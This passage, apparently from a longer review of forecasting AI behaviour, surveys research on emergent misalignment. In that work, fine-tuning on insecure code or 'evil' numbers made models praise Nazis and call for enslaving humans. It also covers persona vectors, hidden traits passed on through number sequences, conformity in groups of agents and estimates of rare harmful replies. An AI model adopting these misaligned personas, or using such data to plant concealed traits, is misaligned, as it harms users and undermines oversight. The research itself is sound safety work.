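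Model size matters for a similar reason. Zhao and colleagues found two groups mainly in networks barely large enough to learn the skill. They suggest that skills compete for capacity in small models, and that the seed influences which ones the model learns. Induction heads need little capacity, and even the smallest models in Aoyama and colleagues' study had 16 attention heads. But those researchers repeated only six settings, with three seeds each. Even if each run had a 10% chance of failing to form induction heads, all 18 would succeed about 15% of the time.

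A stable average benchmark score is weak evidence that any particular ability is stable. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced the sets of Pythia models with ten seeds, concludes that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 over a range of tasks, but their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the starting weights changed and the data order stayed the same.

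### One run or the odds

When the outcome depends on the random seed, researchers can forecast either the distribution across runs or the result of the next run. The distribution covers the share of runs that will acquire the ability and how widely the onset varies among them. Zhao and colleagues' success rates are forecasts of the distribution, like Bedau's probability law for gliders.

Measuring a 50% success rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points takes 25 training runs. Nobody can afford that many for a frontier model, so a developer would have to measure the success rate in small models and extend the trend. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasts should include both the chance of success and the score of a successful run, since the two can change separately. They found that the chance of success rose smoothly, which makes such a forecast plausible. But the rise started abruptly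 at three layers, so the trend may not extend below a minimum size, or may not begin where a forecaster expects.

A precursor can give a better prediction for a single run than the odds alone, without repeating the full run, because it shows partway through training how chance has affected that run so far. In Howe's experiment, the settings alone predicted when the ability would appear to within a range of 1,750 updates, and observing the previous-token head narrowed that range to 300.

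Howe says that researchers cannot use public models to test forecasts for individual seeds, because each configuration has only one run. The Pythia models trained with ten seeds partly remove this obstacle. Their checkpoints are too far apart to show exactly when induction heads form, since most form between updates 512 and 1,000. But some of the small models learned to copy a string much later, and others never did. Researchers could check whether the previous-token heads in early checkpoints distinguish the models that learned late from those that never learned.

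## Broad behaviour changes after narrow fine-tuning

The forecasts so far all concern abilities that someone had already named and could test, such as adding numbers or copying a string. In early 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code also led it to praise Nazi ideology and claim that AI should enslave humans. Forecasters had no trend to extend because nobody had thought to measure how training on insecure code affected these other behaviours.

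### Insecure code and its side effects

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) is the fuller journal account of the 2025 discovery. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help and the reply contains only code, with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful or illegal advice in answer to harmless questions unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with human values.

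To measure this misalignment, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers excluded incoherent answers and counted any other answer as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for one of the small GPT-4o-mini.

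The 20% rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley's team picked the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for flaws, for example to teach a security class. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the apparent intent behind the reply, since the same code helps a teacher but harms a programmer who doesn't know about the flaws.

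Training examples without code can also cause misalignment. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences. Its continuations often included numbers such as 666. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences without the instruction. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers, and did so more often when a question's format resembled that of the training examples.

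### Whether anyone expected it

In the supplement to their article, Betley and colleagues defend calling the effect "emergent" under the 2022 definition because weaker models show little of it. Someone who had tested only GPT-4o-mini would have underestimated the rate in GPT-4.1. But the effect was surprising mainly because even a developer with full access to GPT-4.1 would have had to think of asking a coding model about dinner parties and marriage to find it.

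Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Owain Evans, who supervised the research, on how the team tested whether its results were surprising. They gave researchers who did not know the results a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. It helps that they were asked before they knew the results, because many people say afterwards that a result was obvious.

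Mixing real outcomes with invented ones guards well against hindsight bias. However, the survey measured surprise and did not collect probabilities. Evans later called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Evans also knew of no theory that had predicted the effect. One commentator had correctly predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but a tester could not have used that prediction to choose which behaviours to check.

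### A direction for the model's character

Forecasting such a change requires a quantity that links the training examples to the later answers. Research since the discovery has found candidates inside the network. Each layer of a language model produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. If we treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, a trait can correspond to a direction in it.

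In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues extracted directions for character traits and called them persona vectors. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe the method. Run a model with an instruction to be evil, run it again with an instruction to be kind, and subtract the average activations:

v = h̄(evil) − h̄(kind)

The projection of any activation h onto this direction is a single number,

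s = h · v / |v|

which is higher when the activation lies further towards "evil". This projection is a coarse-graining of the activation. According to Betley and colleagues, adding or subtracting persona vectors changes how much emergent misalignment occurs, both during training and when the finished model answers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched for directions in GPT-4o's activations without naming a trait first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 2.1 million features learned from part of GPT-4o's original training text. They ranked the features by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and kept the top 1,000. Then they added each feature's direction to the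 original GPT-4o's activations to see whether its answers became misaligned, and identified the ten features with the strongest effect.

The most powerful of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. How much it increased after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

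One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad code would then strengthen a malicious character, because doing so makes bad code more likely and reduces the loss. The same character would also give bad answers to everything else.

A single misalignment rate does not describe the whole change in behaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature did produce more factual errors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 data sets. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased.

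The toxic persona feature can also become more active before tests detect misalignment. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5% bad examples, the feature was already much more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code. The increased activity is therefore a warning that a larger share of the same bad data would cause misalignment, but getting this warning requires fine-tuning a model. Because each mixture produced a separate model, the result is not a precursor within one training run.

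### Forecasts made before fine-tuning

A forecaster can skip the fine-tuning by measuring the training examples instead. The first step is to run the original model on the examples and average its activations over the replies. The second is to do the same with the replies that the original model would itself have given to the same questions. The difference, projected onto the trait's direction, is

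D = (h̄(examples) − h̄(own replies)) · v / |v|

If D is large and positive, the examples lie further towards the trait than the model's usual replies do, and training the model to imitate them should move it in that direction. Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so the questions contribute little to D.

The forecast depends on whether the original model represents what is wrong with the examples. Evans suggests that weaker models show less misalignment after training on insecure code partly because they don't represent what is wrong with giving the user such code. If so, a forecaster who used a weak model's activations would get no warning of misalignment in a stronger one.

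Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a related method that doesn't require a named trait. They averaged the original model's activations over the training examples, added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions, and treated the answers as a forecast of its behaviour after fine-tuning. In one test, the training examples looked unrelated to a certain animal, place or politician but were designed to make the model favour it. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each one as its favourite.

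| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, which someone who does not know the outcome may not be able to do. Still, keyword searches and a language model that read the examples detected nothing.

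The same method forecast nearly the same rate of unsafe answers after training on insecure code (44.9%) as on secure code (45.1%), up from 40.8% before training. The actual rates were 45.4% and 47.9%, so secure code raised the rate slightly more in this model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about emergent misalignment, which would require insecure code to raise the rate more.

### Which questions get bad answers

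Li and colleagues forecast something narrower, namely which questions a misaligned model will answer badly. They represented each question by the original model's activations and measured its distance from the average training question:

distance = 1 − cos(question, average training question)

They then fine-tuned the models and had another model score the answers for evilness. Answers tended to be more evil when the question was closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

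The −0.73 figure makes the method look more accurate than it would be for a single question, because the researchers averaged evilness over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that gave the best result. The distance also depends only on the questions, not the replies. Betley's secure and insecure data sets contain the same questions, so a given test question is equally far from both, although only the insecure set causes broad misalignment. Distance can help a forecaster predict which questions will get misaligned answers once there is some other reason to expect misalignment.

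Li and colleagues dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. Models they simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent link between distance and evilness. Directions for misalignment also did not always carry over between data sets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

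This is strong evidence against a single "evil" direction that works for every model and data set. It is weaker evidence against personas in general, because fine-tuning might produce a malicious character only in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) supports that possibility. It examines three remedies, including diluting the bad examples with good ones, after which models could pass ordinary tests but still give misaligned answers in contexts that resembled the bad data. Evans describes a model trained on recipes in which only the seafood dishes contained poison. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

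### A forecast from four signals

Developers most want to know whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set will make it misbehave. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 5,000 such questions, built from 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Each question is whether the fine-tuning will increase one kind of misbehaviour more than harmless fine-tuning would.

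Their best forecaster combines four numbers, all available before the target model is fine-tuned:

- how often this misbehaviour has increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data push towards it, as judged by a language model that inspects the examples
- the highest such rating for any of the misbehaviours, which serves as a measure of breadth
- how often the target model already misbehaves in this way

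A logistic regression fitted to 12 weaker models turns these into a probability that misbehaviour will increase. In tests on the five strongest models and on new data sets, it compared cases where misbehaviour increased with cases where it did not, and 80% of the time it gave the higher probability to the case with the increase. Leading language models that were asked directly and shown a sample of the data were right 48 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

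The regression's probabilities were useful but far from certain. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17 (on the scale where lower is better and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25). The regression scored 0.134. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well as the regression but scored 0.206, worse than the constant 22% forecast.

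The regression relied almost entirely on breadth, which the researchers included because earlier studies had linked emergent misalignment to a broad persona. They tested only data sets of 1,000 examples and measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove risky examples from real training data, the multiple-choice results often improved, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

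### Variation between models and runs

The effect is less regular than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each, and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others were with only one. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (correlation 0.67), but a forecast for a single run of a mid-sized model would have to be a probability.

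The format of the fine-tuning data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average across the data sets and models they tried. Fine-tuning on harmless content can also lead to misalignment. *Position* (2026, not the paper on solvable theories) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences. Changing the text about AI in the original training data gave little protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models that differed in this text, and all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

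Researchers disagree about when the change happens. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during fine-tuning and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the coding task, so they recommend stopping early. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and concluded that early stopping would not be a simple remedy. Its probability of giving misaligned answers began to diverge from that of the secure-code runs after about 40 updates, while the model was still improving at the task.

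The two teams used different models and batch sizes, but part of their disagreement probably comes from how they defined the onset. A significance test can miss a small increase that is visible in the probabilities. There is also no dependable precursor within a run yet. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports no repeatable internal change that predicted the onset. It also attributes an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to a difference in reply length.

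### Finding the variable without seeing the behaviour

Emergent misalignment was unforeseen largely because nobody was measuring the right variable. Researchers now have candidate variables and can use them to rank data sets by risk much better than chance. It is harder to tell whether they could have found these variables before seeing emergent misalignment, since all this work began after models had given misaligned answers.

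The directions existed before the fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors taken from early in a model's pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. In 2024, researchers had already shown that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. But the insecure-code models mostly kept refusing such requests, so someone monitoring only the refusal direction could have missed the change.

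The OpenAI researchers repeated the first step of their search using only the fine-tuning examples, without the questions that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that increased most, so someone who read through those 100 might have become suspicious. The next step, showing that a feature causes misaligned answers, used the misalignment test, and the researchers do not know how well it would work without that test.

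Betley's team had trained the insecure-code models for a different project, on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When the researchers asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, their self-ratings were much lower than usual, so the team investigated. This was empirical monitoring, since the models already existed, but a simple general question was enough, and nobody had to suspect a link between code and Nazism.

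A developer could now project every new data set onto directions for hundreds of traits, but this would catch only the traits on the list, and fine-tuning can produce traits that few people would think to include. Evans's group fine-tuned models on bird names that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century, and some of the models began to answer as if it were still the nineteenth century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention.

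For some data, a forecaster who only reads the examples could not predict the change, even if they knew which trait to look for. Evans's group also had a model that liked owls generate number sequences, then fine-tuned a second model on them. The second model often came to like owls too, but the effect was much stronger when both models were built from the same original model. Evans infers that the numbers probably carry no meaning that another model could recognise. Forecasting the change would require access to the model that will be trained on the numbers.

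## Collective behaviour in groups of AI agents

An agent here is a language model that receives information about other agents and gives an answer that some of them will see. A group of agents is closer to the Game of Life than a single network is, in that the experimenter writes the rule by which the agents interact and can give one agent the same prompt thousands of times to see how it responds. Researchers have used these groups to test how much of a group's behaviour they can forecast from one agent.

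### The naming game

In a naming game, players try to settle on a shared name with nobody in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 identical agents play it with letters. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. An agent's prompt lists its last five encounters but does not mention a larger group, so no agent has an incentive to promote general agreement.

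The agents agreed anyway, and with three of the four models the whole group was using one letter after about 15 rounds (a round has as many encounters as there are agents). Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters. The agreement was foreseeable, because an older mathematical model of the game gives a similar curve and people in laboratory experiments had formed conventions in the same way. But some letters won much more often than others in the experiment, whereas the mathematical model makes every letter equally likely to win.

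Individual preferences partly explain which letter a group settles on. With the full alphabet, groups always settled on A, which single agents overwhelmingly chose on their first move. When the list had ten letters and no A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents had no detectable preference on their first move, but their groups still favoured certain letters.

Ashery and colleagues traced this collective bias in a game with only two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to show a preference even over 10,000 trials. They chose M 48.7% of the time on the second move and 56.3% on the third. The difference came from how the agents responded to mixed histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. As M became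 more common, agents succeeded with it more often, which strengthened its lead.

A tester would therefore miss the bias by asking one agent for a letter, but could find it by giving the same agent invented histories, without assembling a group.

The researchers also measured how hard it is to overturn a convention. They started with groups in which everyone used the same letter, then added agents that always used the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the established letter was the one the group favoured. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without outside pressure. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%, so a forecast based on human behaviour could have been much too high or much too low.

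### Simulating the group from one agent's answers

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, turned the invented histories into a forecasting method. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, an agent can have

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different memories, because each encounter can go four ways. The researchers read the probability of each word from the language model for every memory. They then simulated groups using these stored probabilities, without running the language model again. The results agreed closely with direct runs, and the method worked for groups far too large to run directly.

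Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one or reverse it. Groups of different models also settled on different words, even when the models had nearly the same individual preferences. Given the pair "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

Larger groups were easier to forecast. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group but average out in a large one. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

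For an infinitely large group, Flint and colleagues replaced the individual agents with an equation for x_k, the share of agents that have memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. This is a mean-field theory, in which each agent responds to the average state of the group and not to particular neighbours. Solving it takes the same amount of computation for any number of agents. A forecaster can check whether a small deviation from full agreement would grow or die out. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", deviations from agreement on either word grow, so the group cannot settle on one, and large simulated groups did stay mixed. For some other pairs, agreement on either word is stable, so a forecaster has to follow the equation from the starting state to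 find which word the group settles on.

### One number for following the majority

An even simpler description works when agents have no memory and everyone sees everyone. In the experiments of De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, each of N agents holds one of two opinions with meaningless names such as "k" and "z". At each step, one agent sees a list of all the others' opinions and chooses its own. The researchers swapped the names at random to cancel any preference for a letter. If N₊ agents hold the first opinion and N₋ the second, the state of the group is

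m = (N₊ − N₋)/N

which is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. At β = 0, an agent chooses at random. When 60% of the others hold an opinion, an agent with β = 1.5 chooses it about 65% of the time, and one with β = 3 about 77%.

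Since m fixes the odds of every choice, it is a summary that predicts its own future, like the number of molecules in one of two connected chambers. Counting the opinions as +1 and −1, the agents that choose next will average P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = tanh(βm). The group is therefore in balance when

m = tanh(βm)

If β is 1 or less, tanh(βm) is smaller than m for every positive m, so any lead shrinks and the only solution is m = 0. If β is 1.5, a lead of 0.1 produces new choices that average about 0.15. The lead keeps growing until m reaches about 0.86, with 93% of agents on one side. By symmetry, −0.86 is also a solution. Someone who has measured β can forecast that a large majority will form, but if the agents start evenly split, which opinion the majority holds depends on chance. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet whose atoms all influence one another.

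### The largest group that can agree

A majority of 93% is still not agreement. Close to full agreement, each agent chooses the minority opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), so in a group of N there will be about N · e^(−2β) dissenters. This number falls below one when

β > (ln N)/2

which is the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive by a more careful route. It is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time needed to agree grows only with the logarithm of N. Below it, agreement requires a rare coincidence, and the waiting time grows exponentially with N.

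In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew. It stayed above the threshold in groups of up to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was still above the threshold at 1,000.

A forecaster therefore cannot measure β in a group of 20 and use it for a group of 500. The forecaster can instead measure β for the larger group with a single agent, by giving it an invented list of 499 opinions. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and β may not decline with group size in other models. In a later study with some of the same researchers, β stayed stable or rose slightly with group size in three newer models.

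That study, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of meaningful opinions and nine models. Agents now had preferences, which the researchers represented by a second number, h:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If h is small and β is greater than 1, a group can remain stuck on the opinion its agents would otherwise reject. The largest h for which this can happen is

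h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

or about 0.14 at β = 1.5 and 0.43 at β = 3. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents always moved to "renewable energy", even when nearly all of them started on "fossil fuels". On a question about gender policy, groups that started evenly split always reached one position, but groups that started with 90% on the other side nearly always stayed there. The researchers then ran 20 opinion pairs for each model from a start that went against the agents' preference, and the formula correctly separated the pairs that stayed stuck from those that recovered. To forecast the outcome for a pair that can get stuck, one needs to know the group's starting state as well as β and h.

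### Agents that see only their neighbours

AI agents that act for people on a social network will often see what their own contacts do, just as people do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulates networks of 1,000 agents, where each agent decides whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts have shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it too at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of contacts is the same in both cases, so a curve like P(m), which depends only on that fraction, cannot describe these agents.

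The researchers therefore measured f(j, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when j of its k contacts have done so. An agent reconsiders each time another contact shares, so by the time j contacts have shared, the chance that it has too is

1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(j, k)]

They combined this with each agent's number of contacts to forecast how far a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed. The forecasts closely matched full runs with a language model at every point of the network. The forecasts failed when they averaged f over agents with different numbers of contacts. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the averaged version predicted that any post could take over with a handful of initial sharers, but in the full runs a post needed between 6% and 15% of all agents.

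As Baumann and Starnini acknowledge, the simplicity of their agents makes the success of the full measurement less surprising. The agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two numbers, so f described them completely. The experiments used one small model, one prompt and four posts, yet measuring f took about two million queries per post.

Whether agents keep the same contacts can also change the outcome. The 2026 paper *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* returns to two word pairs on which large groups of Llama agents fail to agree when any agent can meet any other. On some networks, groups did agree on "young" or "old". When the researchers held each agent's number of contacts fixed but continually changed the contacts, agreement disappeared in every run, with groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. A mean-field equation leaves out these lasting contacts.

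### Different agents and open choices

The forecasts so far also assume that all agents are copies of one model and choose from a short list. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) relaxed the first assumption and part of the second. They ran about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, for eight rounds. Each agent had its own personality or expertise and exchanged short written arguments with friendly and unfriendly contacts, but it still had to take one of two sides on a mathematics problem or a political statement.

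A fitted formula predicts an agent's next opinion from its profile, the question and the opinions of its contacts, with different weights for friends and opponents. On questions left out of the fit, it predicted the next round with 75 to 86% accuracy, on a scale where assuming that no agent changes its opinion scores 50%. Given only the opening opinions, it was 61 to 77% accurate over all eight rounds, a modest gain over the 53 to 65% scored by assuming no change. Results were similar for a group of 64 agents that combined GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

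A rule that predicts agents' next step well can still be wrong about where the group ends up. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), agents held beliefs of varying strength, and a standard averaging rule predicted their next beliefs reasonably well but got the group's final state wrong.

El and colleagues obtained their weights by watching groups interact, so their forecasts are extrapolations from other groups, not from tests of individual agents. This may be hard to avoid in groups that mix different models. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) reports that a model's susceptibility to influence changes when its peers are different models rather than copies of itself. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), groups of people and AI agents passed through three distinct regimes as the proportion of agents rose, so interpolating linearly between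 an all-human group and an all-AI group would have been misleading.

A longer list of options causes trouble even for identical agents. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, let up to 150 agents draw on 10,000 words. A listener who accepts a word drops all its others, and one who refuses keeps them and adds the new word if it lacks it. Let π be the chance that a listener accepts a word it already has, and φ the chance that it accepts a new one. Their mean-field theory predicts that the group will move towards agreement if

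3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

With the model Phi-3 and very little randomness in its answers, π was about 0.75 and φ about 0, which easily meets the condition. Yet the group had about seven words in use after 90,000 encounters. With much more randomness, π was about 0.30 and φ about 0.04, which fails the condition, but the group converged faster. The agents in the first group had collected more than 30 words each, which slowed convergence in a way the two rates do not capture. A group of 150 can also reach agreement by chance when the theory for an infinite group predicts that it will not.

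### What to measure before running a group

Testing agents in isolation is enough to predict a group's behaviour if the agents' own preferences outweigh the influence of others. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 study of agents on a square grid, found that preferences outweighed influence in three small models. Groups of these agents appeared to reach a consensus, but mainly because every agent preferred the same label. The study recommends comparing the strength of that preference with that of the neighbours' influence. Isolated tests cannot measure this influence, so a tester has to vary the opinions of invented neighbours at least once before relying on isolated tests.

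Where other agents affect an agent's behaviour, measuring one agent's responses is enough to predict the group if the tester can cover every situation the agent will meet and knows who interacts with whom. This is component analysis with agents as the components. The number of possible situations limits this method. Flint and colleagues needed to cover 1,365 possible memories for a game with two words, but in the original game with ten letters, each encounter has 100 possible outcomes, so five encounters give about ten billion possible memories. A forecaster would have to find a way to summarise the memories without changing the agent's answers, or sample the common ones and accept some error.

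When agents can talk freely and use tools, developers can no longer list the situations they will face, because an agent that edits a shared file or runs a program changes what the others face next in ways the prompt didn't specify. In the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, agents bid virtual money for the chance to act on tasks such as chip design, and gradually developed specialised roles that no engineer had assigned. On several tasks, groups of limited agents beat a more powerful system working alone. Some general predictions are still possible. *Building MCP-native hierarchical AI scientist ecosystems*, a perspective article on research teams made up of agents, predicts that uncoordinated teams will duplicate work and lose track of shared assumptions as they grow, partly because the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten agents to 4,950 among 100. But a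 developer can't predict from this which roles will form or which assumption will go wrong.

To learn how a group of agents will behave, a developer has to run it more than once. El and colleagues ran each of their groups four more times with the same agents, question and network, varying only the randomness in word choice, and the repeats often ended differently. Their formula predicted how common each type of outcome would be to within about three to five percentage points on average, but it could not reliably predict which one a particular group would reach.

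## What testing and monitoring can establish

A developer who has no derivation, trend or precursor for a behaviour can still run the system and count how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose it never occurs in 1,000 tests. If each test independently has a probability p of producing it, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^1000, which drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a behaviour never appears in 1,000 independent tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than about 0.3%. For n such tests, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

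A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 occurrences in a million uses. The developer would need about three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one in a million, but most evaluation sets contain only hundreds or thousands of queries. If a behaviour's true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing it, but a million uses will contain it about 100 times.

The calculation assumes the tester recognises every occurrence of the behaviour. If the tester notices only a fraction d of occurrences, the limit becomes 3/(nd), so missing half of them doubles the limit.

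### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The sampling limit doesn't account for how close a model came to failing a clean test. A model might refuse two dangerous requests in testing, yet comply with the first once in a hundred tries and with the second once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour, and they use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of queries to forecast the highest ones in a large set.

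Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Someone with 1,000 test queries can estimate Q(100) directly, but may need to know Q(100,000). Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

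ln(share above ψ) = b − aψ

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the probability gives

−ln Q(n) = A / n^α

where α = 1/a and A = e^(−b/a). This is the form of the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, with the number of queries in place of computation. If Q(100) were 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) were 10⁻⁶, for instance, the exponent would shrink by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast for Q(10,000) would be 10^(−4.5), or about 1 in 32,000, and for Q(100,000) about 1 in 2,400.

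In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100, 500 or 1,000 of these requests, then forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful reply.

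The tail method's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer too confident.

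Many small risks can also add up. If each query gets one reply, the probability of at least one harmful reply is

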